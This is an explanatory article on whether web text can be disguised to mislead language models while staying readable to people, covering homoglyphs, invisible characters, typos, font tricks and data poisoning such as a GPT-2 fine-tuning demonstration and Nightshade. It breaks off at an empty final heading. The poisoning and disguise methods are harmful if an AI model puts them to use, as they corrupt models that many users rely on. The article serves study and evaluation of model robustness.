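# Can content be written to mislead language models while staying clear to humans?

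## How people and language models take in the same text

Text misleads language models while staying clear to humans if people understand it correctly but a language model misreads it or learns something wrong from it. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it practises on a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to add something to that text. Some writers, artists and programmers who object to the use of their work have tried to make pages that work normally for human visitors but are useless or harmful to the companies that copy them.

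People and models rarely receive a web page in the same form, even when both end up with the same sentence, such as "The museum is closed on Mondays" on a museum's website.

### Three routes from one page

The museum's server stores the sentence as a row of numbers, one per character, inside HTML, the code that describes a web page. In Unicode, the international standard that assigns numbers to characters, the capital "M" of "Mondays" is 77 and the "a" is 97. A visitor's browser looks up the drawing for each number in a font and displays the drawings on the screen as pixels. The visitor sees only these shapes, not the numbers, and if a letter is distorted, she can usually still work out the word from her knowledge of English and of museums.

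Web text usually reaches a language model without being displayed on a screen first. A scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects each page's code instead. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008, does much of this copying. According to its *About* page, a typical monthly crawl covers more than two billion pages, which the organisation distributes as raw code and as extracted plain text. The page also cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

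Before training, an extractor reduces a web page's code to plain text, removing menus, hidden elements and styling. A quality filter, which is a rule or a small model, then selects documents for the training set. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors over the same Common Crawl pages and applied the same filtering to each output. Of all the pages that passed the filter, 61 per cent passed with only one extractor. One of the three, jusText, generally drops tables. If a museum listed its opening hours in a table, "closed on Mondays" would probably not reach a model trained on jusText's output, even though no one had tried to disguise it. Li and colleagues also mixed table-rich pages into the training data and tested the resulting models on questions about tables. The model trained on the best extractor's version of those pages scored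 11.9 per cent, and the one trained on jusText's version scored 1.6 per cent.

Those three extractors follow fixed rules. *AICC* (2025), a training corpus built from Common Crawl, instead uses a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to pick out a page's main text. The text extracted from a page depends on the extractor, so a trick that defeats one may not affect another.

A language model generally works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into them. The tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of character strings, usually compiled by counting how often strings occur. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens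 and rare words are split into several. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which may be one token for one tokeniser and "dog" plus "s" for another. The tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. For each number, the model looks up a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training, and it receives the text only as these vectors.

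Pretraining then runs the model on "The museum is closed on" and checks what probability *p* it gave to the token that comes next in the text. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 if the model gave "Mondays" a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the museum really closes on Mondays.

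Many current models can also take the page as an image, for instance when an AI agent works from screenshots. The software draws the page as a browser would, then either cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, or uses a text-recognition program to turn the picture back into characters. Both methods start from the same pixels a human visitor sees, so a mismatch between the stored character codes and the drawn letters has no effect. But rendering billions of pages takes far more computing than copying their code, and Common Crawl distributes code and extracted text, not pictures of pages.

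### Where the readings part

The characters stored in a text can differ from the ones on the screen. A font can draw an "M" for a code that normally means another letter, so that a visitor reads "Mondays" and a scraper copies gibberish or a different word. ShieldFont, a font aimed at scrapers, is an example. A simpler method is to use homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes. The Cyrillic "а" has the code 1072 and in most fonts looks exactly like the Latin "a", code 97. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) is a standard about this confusion, written mainly to stop fraudsters from imitating web addresses. To compare two strings, a program replaces every character with a standard representative of its look-alikes; if the results match, the strings are "confusable". The Consortium's example is "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а".

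The standard treats people as easier to confuse than machines, noting that "a machine has no difficulty distinguishing between any two different character sequences". But distinguishing them so exactly causes problems for a language model. If one letter of "Mondays" is Cyrillic, the word no longer matches its usual vocabulary entry, and the tokeniser splits it into fragments that seldom occur together in training text.

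Invisible characters have the same effect. A zero-width space between two letters changes nothing on the screen but splits the word for the tokeniser. Deleting all such characters would be a crude remedy, because some have legitimate uses. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joining character in the middle and "names of" without it.

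How well a model handles altered text depends partly on its tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers and gave them easy questions in plain and altered forms. When the questions used Unicode's styled letters, such as enclosed ones, accuracy fell on average by 53 per cent of its original level, which would take a model from 80 per cent correct to about 38. One model lost only 11 per cent, because its tokeniser first converts styled letters to ordinary ones. That conversion does not help with a Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter in Unicode. The fourteen models had about one billion parameters each, which is very small for 2026, but Altıntaş and colleagues also tested larger, industry-scale models and found them only modestly more robust.

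The museum could also use ordinary characters but alter the spelling or layout, as in "Th musem is clsed on Mndays", or put stray spaces inside the words. The text on the screen then matches the underlying characters. A person can work out the words from context, often without slowing down much, while the tokeniser again produces unusual fragments. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 edits to text, most of which change the tokens but not the meaning, and lists twelve cases in which an edit as slight as a doubled space turned a model's right answer to a science question wrong. Such cases need careful interpretation. Swapping "their" for "there" and similar pairs changed around fifty answers on each model Tran tested, yet overall accuracy hardly moved, because the edit corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. A model like that is unstable, which is different from being unable to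 read the text.

Text with ordinary characters and spelling can still mislead a reader. If a museum closed permanently six years ago and a columnist in the local paper writes, "Visitors should note that the museum is closed on Mondays," residents will recognize the joke. A model without information about the closure will read the sentence as a statement of opening hours, and so will a tourist. Irony that depends on shared knowledge separates readers who have that knowledge from those who don't, and the second group includes people as well as models.

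A model may also interpret a text correctly and still be made worse by training on it. If ten thousand pages state that a certain museum closes on Mondays when it does not, a model trained on them will tend to repeat the claim, because the training loss, −log *p*, is lower when the model predicts what the pages contain. The same model will still correctly explain what one of those pages means. Placing material in training data to change or damage the resulting model is called data poisoning, and it is the aim of protest projects such as Poison Fountain.

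vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, an early blog post, gives a small demonstration. Its author took GPT-2, a primitive language model with 117 million parameters, and fine-tuned it, meaning that she gave it a short extra round of training, on about 52,000 questions and answers. Among them she shuffled 100 copies of a single exchange, in plain English, that recommended an invented app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The finished model recommended the app for that question, for rewordings of it, and for a question about getting a flight to New York. Ten copies had no consistent effect. The experiment establishes that readable text can do this to a model. It says little about how much text an outsider would need in pretraining, where the data are vastly larger and no one can count on a hundred identical copies surviving.

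Conversely, some pages contain instructions that machines can read but people cannot see, for example in code comments or invisible characters. Tran distinguishes these edits from those that preserve meaning. They belong to a separate subject, prompt injection, which is the smuggling of commands into a model's input.

### Nothing, misreading and mislearning

A model can fail on a text in three ways. It may never receive the text, because the extractor dropped the sentence or a filter removed the page. It may misread the text, which means it receives the text but fails to recover the meaning that people get. Or it may mislearn, which means that training on the text changes the model in a lasting and wrong way, whether or not it would read that text correctly when asked.

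People who write disguised text (text altered so that humans still read the intended meaning and a machine gets something else or nothing) often hope to cause mislearning and cite misreading as proof, but misreading does not establish mislearning. A chatbot may misread a notice full of Cyrillic letters, but if a filter discards that notice before training, it has no effect on later models. The GPT-2 experiment also produced mislearning from sentences with nothing difficult in them. Each outcome therefore needs a different test. Checking the extracted data shows whether a model gets nothing from the text. Asking a model about the text while it is in view tests for misreading. Testing for mislearning requires comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the text, which is expensive and therefore rarely done.

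If a page has no effect on a model, that may satisfy an author who only wants to keep the page out of training, but anyone hoping to damage the model has failed.

### Trained in, or looked up

Retrieval, in which a deployed system fetches web pages while it answers, is another source of confusion. The model receives the page along with the user's question and uses it to answer, but its weights don't change.

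OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programs for training and for retrieving pages to answer users. OpenAI lists GPTBot, which collects pages for possible use in training, OAI-SearchBot, which feeds ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when a user asks a question. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. However, if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search.

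Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, shows how easily people could mistake retrieval for training-data poisoning. Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. No company pretrains and releases a model that quickly, which suggests the systems retrieved the page through search. Another reporter's failed attempt to displace him also suggests retrieval. Katie Notopoulos put up a rival page naming herself champion, but Germain said his story had more weight in search because several other pages, including his own BBC article, already carried it. His page was an ordinary lie in undisguised text, and a person who read it might have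 believed it too.

To show that such a falsehood had entered a model's weights, a tester would at least have to ask the model about it with web access turned off. Retrieval still matters, because a model can also misread a disguised page when it fetches one.

### What "clear to humans" has to specify

People who claim that a text stays readable for humans usually mean humans who have good eyesight and are fluent in the language. A blind visitor who uses a screen reader, software that speaks a page aloud, depends on the stored characters just as a scraper does. W3C's *Technique F71*, part of the web's accessibility guidance, gives the example of the word "cook" spelled with two Greek letters, a Cyrillic one and a Latin "k". The word looks right in a browser, but text-to-speech software cannot make sense of it. Under that guidance, a page with such spelling and no text alternative fails an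 accessibility requirement. With jokes, whether people understand the text depends instead on whether they know the background.

To be usable, a claim that altered text stays clear to people should include which group of readers was tested, how long they took and what share understood the intended meaning, along with the same group's results on the unaltered text. Someone might need ten seconds to read a notice without vowels and two to read a normal one, and few visitors will spend ten seconds on it. If one reader in ten misreads "Mndys", some people will come to the museum when it is closed.

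Much of the research takes a shortcut in checking whether people can still understand the altered text. Tran had a language model judge whether edited sentences kept their meaning, using only six inputs. A language model is a poor substitute for human readers when language models are suspected of misreading such text, and this one gave low scores to the character-level edits, which Tran expects people to understand. Altıntaş and colleagues did better by having native speakers prepare the altered questions, but someone who already knows the original sentence tends to overestimate how easily a stranger could read the altered one.

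## The argument that disguised text cannot last, and its weak points

If people can read a disguised text, they can probably teach a machine to read it too. This is the main reason to doubt that any such text will mislead models for long.

No fixed disguise will mislead models for ever. Suppose the museum publishes its notices in a spelling scheme that visitors can read and current models can't. A company that wants the notices can pay someone to type out a thousand of them in ordinary English, which takes a little over eight hours at thirty seconds each. If the museum used a publicly available tool, the company can instead run ordinary text through that tool to produce as many pairs of disguised and plain text as it likes. A model trained on either set of pairs will probably learn the scheme and be able to read the museum's other notices. The museum can invent a new scheme, but it can't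 change the copies of its old pages that archives and companies already hold, and anyone who later builds a better model can use it to read those copies.

It follows only that someone will eventually be able to read the old notices. Perhaps nobody will bother, or it may take a long time, and models trained in the meantime may be harmed.

### The published version, about faces

The clearest published form of the argument concerns photographs. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that slightly alter a person's pictures before she posts them. People hardly notice the changes. A facial recognition system trained on the altered pictures is supposed to learn the wrong features and fail to recognise her in an unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera.

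Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game played in rounds. In each round, users post newly altered pictures, and the trainer collects them and may train on everything collected so far. Both sides can improve their methods, but users can't alter pictures that the trainer already holds. If the trainer finds a method in round ten that resists every tool used up to round six, it can train on the pictures from the first six rounds and ignore the rest. Faces change slowly, so the old pictures are enough. A user's pictures therefore have to defeat every method that anyone ever finds. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect no arms race and recommend legislation instead.

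In a set of slides, Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, explained the point through the order of two logical phrases, "for every" and "there is" (Carlini, 2022). For every model, there is usually some altered picture that fools it. Lasting protection requires the much stronger condition that there is a single altered picture that fools every model. Similarly, every lock may have a key even if no single key opens every lock.

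The experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities. When people had altered all their online pictures with the tools, a standard model misidentified them 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. The researchers then ran the tools over other people's photographs and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. After that, it made no more errors on protected people than on the average user. The researchers also built a detector that found 99.8 per cent of altered pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were altered.

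A trainer has to know about the tools to do all this. But an "oblivious" trainer, who is unaware of them and just adopts newer models as they appear, also did well. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and did not work against a model published in March 2021. Its makers released a stronger version in April 2021, which always fooled the model it was designed for. But if a person had altered half her pictures with the old version and half with the new one, that model's error rate was only 6 per cent.

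Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that altered pictures lose their effect on newer models outside facial recognition too. They altered pictures to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015. The pictures also fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. New alterations could still have fooled the later models.

### How soon a disguise might fail

Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 0.3 probability of breaking any given disguise. About half of all disguises would then fail within two generations, and about 17% would survive five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In general, if the chance of a break in each generation is p, the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any p above zero.

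Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the generations are independent, so that a disguise which has survived four of them is as likely as a new one to survive the next. That is doubtful. A disguise may have survived because nobody tried to read it, and nobody may try next time either. Suppose half of all disguises are too obscure for anyone to try to read, and each generation has a 0.6 chance of breaking any one of the others. The average chance of a break in the first generation is still 0.3. But the chance that a disguise picked at random survives five generations is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.51, which is three times the figure under independence, and nearly all the survivors are obscure ones.

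Dependence between methods of disguise can also hurt the person using them. If a company starts to read pages as images, homoglyphs, invisible characters and misleading fonts all stop working in the same year, so a site gains little by combining them.

### What the trainer needs

The oblivious trainer never had to notice that anyone had altered the pictures. Misspelt text is similar, since a model that gets better at reading misspelt words in general will also read the museum's notices better. A misleading font is harder to overcome. If a scraper copies "Tuesdays" where visitors see "Mondays", a better language model will understand the copy and still get the day wrong. To correct the error, somebody has to suspect the page and have the font file, which an archive of extracted text doesn't contain. Rereading old copies with better tools helps only if the copies preserve what people saw. A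 photograph altered with Fawkes still shows the face, but a text extract may have lost the displayed letters, which were all that human readers relied on.

If disguised text follows a scheme, a model can learn it from examples paired with their meanings. Such pairs help much less with jokes like the columnist's, because each joke depends on a separate fact.

Pairs are also easy to produce only while the company can get the tool, or while many pages share one scheme. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible tool that would use secret random choices for each user, so that learning to resist one person's alterations wouldn't help with another's. Designing one was an open problem when they wrote, and they expected that a trainer could still defeat it by waiting for better models.

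Breaking a disguise also has to be worth the money. If a company spends $20,000 on breaking a scheme that 200 pages use, it pays $100 a page, and few web pages are worth that much to it. If 20 million pages use the scheme, it pays a tenth of a cent a page. So a popular disguise is worth breaking, while an obscure one may last for years but keeps very little text away from models. Hardening a model against disguises might make it worse on ordinary material, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a way to avoid this in face recognition. Their system ran the most accurate model first and used the hardened one only when the first had low confidence. It sent fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary pictures through both models, and it was at least as accurate on those pictures as the first model alone.

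New disguises may also appear faster than trainers break old ones. If someone releases one disguise per generation, and each has the same 0.7 chance of surviving each generation, then on average 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or about 3.3, will be working at any time, counting the newest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could dismiss this possibility because an old photograph can still be used to identify a face years later. Much text, however, goes out of date. A company can't learn the museum's 2030 opening hours from its 2026 notices, so a museum that keeps changing its scheme may keep its current notices unreadable to models even after they can read the old ones. The argument about faces applies best to text that keeps its value, such as a novel or a reference work.

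The argument also applies only where the trainer moves last. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that people who alter the input to a finished model have the advantage, because they can adapt to a defence the model's owner has already committed to. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is this kind of contest, since a website can replace the test once programs learn to pass it. Retrieval is another, since the museum can change its page between a chatbot's visits.

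### Glaze

Artists have tested these questions in practice with Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago. Both work on pictures, not text, but they have a longer record of releases, breaks and repairs than any text disguise aimed at language models.

Glaze is a defence against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a general image generator on as few as 20 works by one artist to produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze makes small changes to the works beforehand, so that the generator learns a different style from the one people see. A realistic charcoal portrait might look to the model something like a Jackson Pollock. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported that the tool disrupted mimicry more than 92 per cent of the time under normal conditions and more than 85 per cent against countermeasures. More than a thousand artists took part in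 their surveys.

Shan and colleagues knew the argument from facial recognition and tested Glaze against the hardened training that had defeated Fawkes. Artists still rated Glaze's protection successful more than 88 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each system produces. A weakened disturbance often does not change the name that a facial recognition system outputs, but it still shows in a generated picture, and a mimic needs high-quality pictures. This is a good reason to expect Glaze to last longer than Fawkes, though not for ever, and Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" about its long-term prospects.

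The first serious challenge to Glaze came within the year, from a removal method called IMPRESS. Glaze's makers replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the method had little effect except for famous historical artists, whose work the generator had already learned.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. They showed people pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art, and asked which was better. The score is how often people chose the picture from protected art, and 50 per cent means the protection had no effect. After the researchers treated the protected art with ready-made image tools, the median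 score was above 40 per cent for each of the three protections. It was about the same for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) as for historical ones (42.2 per cent), so the artists' fame no longer explained why removing the protection worked. Even when the researchers did not try to remove Glaze, its score was 30 per cent, while by their estimate Glaze's own evaluation implied 10 per cent at most. The difference apparently arose because they used a different, equally ordinary training script.

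Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might have been stricter about style, though most people who buy pictures are not artists. More important for the general argument, the most successful removal methods used only techniques that existed before the protections did, so defeating the protections did not require a new generation of models.

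In reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the best of these methods had a significant effect on the first version of the tool and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it also destroys detail in the original, especially in faces and textured art, so a mimic who removes the protection also loses part of the style. They disagreed most about what the result implies, arguing that "security is an ongoing battle" and that virus scanners and spam filters are useful without any guarantee that they will stop future threats. They released version 2.1, which resists the new method better, and expected artists to treat their pictures again as needed.

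Hönig and colleagues had pointed out that treating a picture again does not protect the copies that others have already saved. How much this matters depends on the artist. In the surveys for the Glaze paper, more than 81 per cent of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their older styles, so an update is still useful to them. An artist whose style stays the same is in much the same position as someone trying to protect photos of their face, because the old copies still show what they want to protect.

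The repair itself was soon under pressure. *GLEAN* (2024), published about three months after version 2.1, reported promising results in removing that version's protection.

### Nightshade and LightShed

Nightshade's altered pictures are meant to spoil a general image generator for all its users. Its makers proposed it as a deterrent against companies that ignore artists' requests to be left out of training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading generator of the time, produced for a given prompt. Fifty would probably make it draw a cow whenever someone asked for a car. So few are needed because only a tiny share of the pictures a generator learns from concern any one thing, even though there may be hundreds of millions in total. In a widely used training set, about 0.1 per cent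 of the pictures had captions mentioning dogs.

The argument about fixed disguises barely addresses damage already done. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 pictures and then continued its training on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked 84 per cent of the time. That is a small number of pictures for such training, and the effect did weaken as clean pictures were added to the mix, so much longer training might have removed it. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned pictures certainly would. But a company has to discover the damage before it does either, and a disguise may already have harmed a released model by the time trainers learn to read it.

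Learning to read a disguise also doesn't always stop it from doing harm. Shan and colleagues tested a defence against Nightshade in which a captioning model writes new captions to replace the pictures' original ones. The captioning model often correctly named what a person would see in the altered pictures. A generator trained on these new captions still learned the wrong thing, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 per cent. The captioner and the generator were separate models that process pictures differently, so no single model both understood the pictures and mislearned from them. With plain text such as the planted wifi advice, one model can both understand the text and learn the wrong thing from it. A company that could read every disguise would still have to work out which readable pages were false, and whether labelling them as false is enough to protect a model trained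 on them.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) gave trainers a strong tool against protected pictures. The researchers used the protection tools to generate examples, then trained a system to recognise the alterations and remove them. This is almost exactly the step in the museum example from easily made pairs to a capable learner. The Glaze team had kept their code closed to make such work harder, but anyone who can run a tool can collect its output. LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any unaltered ones, and Foerster and colleagues found that a single model could recognise alterations made by several tools.

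An artist who only wanted to stay out of the training data loses nothing if a company uses such a detector to discard her pictures, but she does lose if the company cleans them and trains on them. As a deterrent, Nightshade depends on poisoned pictures being hard to find among millions of others, and a detector with almost no errors removes most of that difficulty. Still, this is a laboratory result, and a company would have to know about the detector and choose to run it. The team behind LightShed put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million and said it wanted to help develop protections that could withstand stronger opponents.

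By late 2026 the published evidence favoured the trainers. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reported the result in its title and repeated the 2021 argument that whoever protects a picture gets only one chance. In July 2026 the Glaze website still described the tool as "not a permanent solution" and listed two known attacks, IMPRESS and the method of Hönig and colleagues, but not LightShed. The current version in November was 2.2, which added support for new graphics cards, according to Glaze's page *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. The last update that the page described as resisting an attack was 2.1, from 2024. New disguises for text were still appearing, including ShieldFont, which Foley (2026) reported on in July in *This free font "poisons" AI*.

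## Experiments on altered spelling and characters

Researchers were testing language software on altered text years before ShieldFont appeared, and their results can help check the prediction that disguises stop working over time. In 2019, Steffen Eger and colleagues replaced letters with visually similar characters, and the software of the time failed on text that people could still read. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Nicholas Boucher and colleagues reported similar failures from changes that readers can't see, such as invisible characters. In 2023, Cao and colleagues scrambled words until people could hardly read them, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, restored the text almost perfectly.

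This was probably due to the ordinary misspellings in GPT-4's training text, an explanation that *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) suggests for large models in general. If so, OpenAI was like the oblivious trainer in the facial recognition study, who defeats a disguise without trying to.

### Why scrambled words stay readable

A popular internet text written in jumbled words claims that a Cambridge study found letter order hardly matters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Sperduti and Moreo point out that the attribution is false, and that people can read such text, but with some difficulty. According to the reading research summarised in *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025), word recognition stays fairly stable while the outer letters are intact, and readers infer much of the rest from the sentence. For example, after "The nurse gave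 the patient a", a reader already half expects "medicine".

Few English words become identical to another if the order of their middle letters is ignored. Sperduti and Moreo counted them in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts totalling roughly 100 million words. Of about 1.09 million distinct word forms, only 1,372 (0.12 per cent) collide with another, as "form" does with "from". But some of these words are very common. They occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one word in forty.

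Context settles most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word and had BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in sentences, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6 per cent of the time, which would leave about one in every 1,200 words of text wrong. But BERT saw the rest of the sentence in normal spelling, so it would do worse on fully scrambled text. It also chose wrongly more than half the time between "spectre" and "sceptre", which fit similar sentences.

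Sperduti and Moreo then trained small BERT-type models from scratch on scrambled Wikipedia text. A model trained on normal text averaged 0.712 on a set of language tests. A model trained on text with the middle letters of each word in alphabetical order averaged 0.675, but reached 0.709 with four times as much training. When they put all the letters of longer words in alphabetical order, the score stayed at about 0.694 however long they trained. So scrambling only the middle letters destroyed little information and mainly slowed learning. But alphabetical order is an easy case because each word always gets the same new form. If the museum always misspelled "Mondays" in the same way, a model trained on its pages would learn a second spelling. Random scrambling would give the word many forms, each rarer.

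Models seem to reconstruct scrambled words differently from people. Wei and colleagues took words of ten letters or more that a model normally receives as one token, scrambled them to different degrees and gave them to Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's internal vector for the last fragment of the scrambled word was to its vector for the intact word, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. With a quarter of the inner letters out of place, the two nearly matched by the final layer. With all of them out of place, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Blanking out the surrounding sentence made hardly any difference.

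Wei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the letters, while people turn to context when the letters aren't enough to identify a word. The experiment probably understates the models' use of context. A Llama model processes text from left to right, so the words after a scrambled word can't affect the vector at that point, though they can affect the model's final answer. Wei and colleagues tested no human readers and relied on earlier research for the comparison with people.

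### Typos and the size of the model

A few typos can make small open models (models that anyone can download and run) much less accurate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in every tenth word of four sets of test questions. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost 11 to 17 percentage points of accuracy on average. Inserting "um" and "you know" made the questions longer but had almost no effect, which suggests that the misspelled words caused the loss.

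Swapped letters affected larger models less, at least on school maths problems. The four small models lost between 27 and 49 per cent of their original scores, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, lost about 14 per cent. Among OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4o fell from 85 to 67 per cent correct and GPT-5.4 from 97 to 82.

Many of these errors would also mislead a person. If a swap turns a price of $48 into $84, nobody can recover the original from the question. When a swap changed a number, the small models failed 77 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 33 per cent when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as transparent to human readers, but they didn't test this on people, and it is wrong for the numbers. Their Chinese test, which replaced characters with neighbours in the Unicode numbering, lowered Llama 3.3's score by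 30 points, but they give no evidence that a Chinese reader could tell which characters were meant.

Zhu and colleagues also found that errors of the kind text-recognition software makes hardly lowered Llama 3.3's scores, even though they broke words into more fragments than typos did. They think this is because those fragments had already appeared in the models' training text. If they are right, an unusual alteration should mislead models most when it is new, and less as examples of it enter training text.

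Correcting the text before the model read it sometimes reduced accuracy further. A spelling checker recovered some of the lost accuracy on mistyped letters but lowered it on swapped ones, where it often chose a real but wrong word. When an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the questions itself, its score on one test fell from 73 to 13 per cent because it changed facts that the answers depended on. A company that used such a model to clean up disguised pages could introduce more errors than the disguise would have caused.

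*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of change on the same models. Word-level edits included typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and missing small words such as "of". Padding added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after a question. The table shows the accuracy lost to the most harmful edit of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

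| Model | Parameters | Word-level edits | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not public | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | not public | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| **Open** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 |
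| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 |

Model size made little difference to the word-level losses. Going from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, an eightfold increase in size, reduced the loss by less than two points. However, these are worst cases, and the edits were heavy. By default, each word had a 50 per cent chance of getting a typo. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only about two per cent.

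Romanou and colleagues checked more carefully than most that their altered questions stayed usable. Three annotators compared samples of the original and altered questions, and a language model judged 2,400 more pairs and found only five in which the edit had removed something essential. But the annotators saw the original beside the altered version, and nobody measured how well or how quickly people answered the altered questions alone. People would probably also make a few more mistakes with a typo in every second word, so Claude's loss of two per cent can't show that they read the text better than it does.

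The two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to mistyped letters when it reasoned at length before answering and 9.3 when it didn't, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. They used only 400 questions for each setting, so the gap could be partly chance. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, reducing Claude's average loss on the most harmful word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

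There is little other evidence on whether model size matters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested typos inside Korean syllable blocks, each made of several letters, and found that larger models coped no better. Some studies, such as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), can't show how large models handle altered text that people can still read. That paper tested only GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and some of its changes replaced characters at random, whether or not a person could still read the result.

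### What a lower score means

A lower score doesn't establish that a model has misread anything. For example, padding leaves every word of the question intact, yet the most harmful kind lowered the smaller Llama model's score by more than 21 points.

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, got a similar effect by adding one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, fell from 59 to 46 per cent correct, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 65 to 60. The models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the losses were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, so much of the damage came from the test format. Test format may also explain much of the drop when a model scores worse on questions about a disguised web page.

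A better test is to ask the model what the text says. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SinoGlyphBench*, using Chinese posts, some of them abusive, in which they had split characters into their parts or replaced parts with look-alikes from other scripts. They also showed 572 altered characters, without context, to two annotators, who identified the original 99 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the characters were legible, though the annotators knew they were solving puzzles and did not read whole posts.

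Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then classified each post as hostile, abusive, harmless or unclear. Of the posts they had classified correctly in the original form, they classified only 75.7 per cent correctly after the alteration. Overall accuracy fell by only five points because many wrong answers became right, much as Tran found with "their" and "there". The categories were also hard to apply. When two people labelled the posts independently, their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

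Wang and colleagues had each model write down the characters it saw, then its interpretation of the message, and then its decision. The first mistake was in the transcription in 17 to 34 per cent of cases, in the interpretation in 10 to 15 per cent, and in the decision in 27 to 39 per cent, depending on how strictly they compared the texts. In the last group, the model had understood the post, but its decision differed from the official label. Some of the transcription errors may also be successful readings, since a model that silently wrote the normal character would be marked wrong. The share of real misreadings could therefore be from about a tenth to nearly half. All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

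### When a chatbot answers a different question

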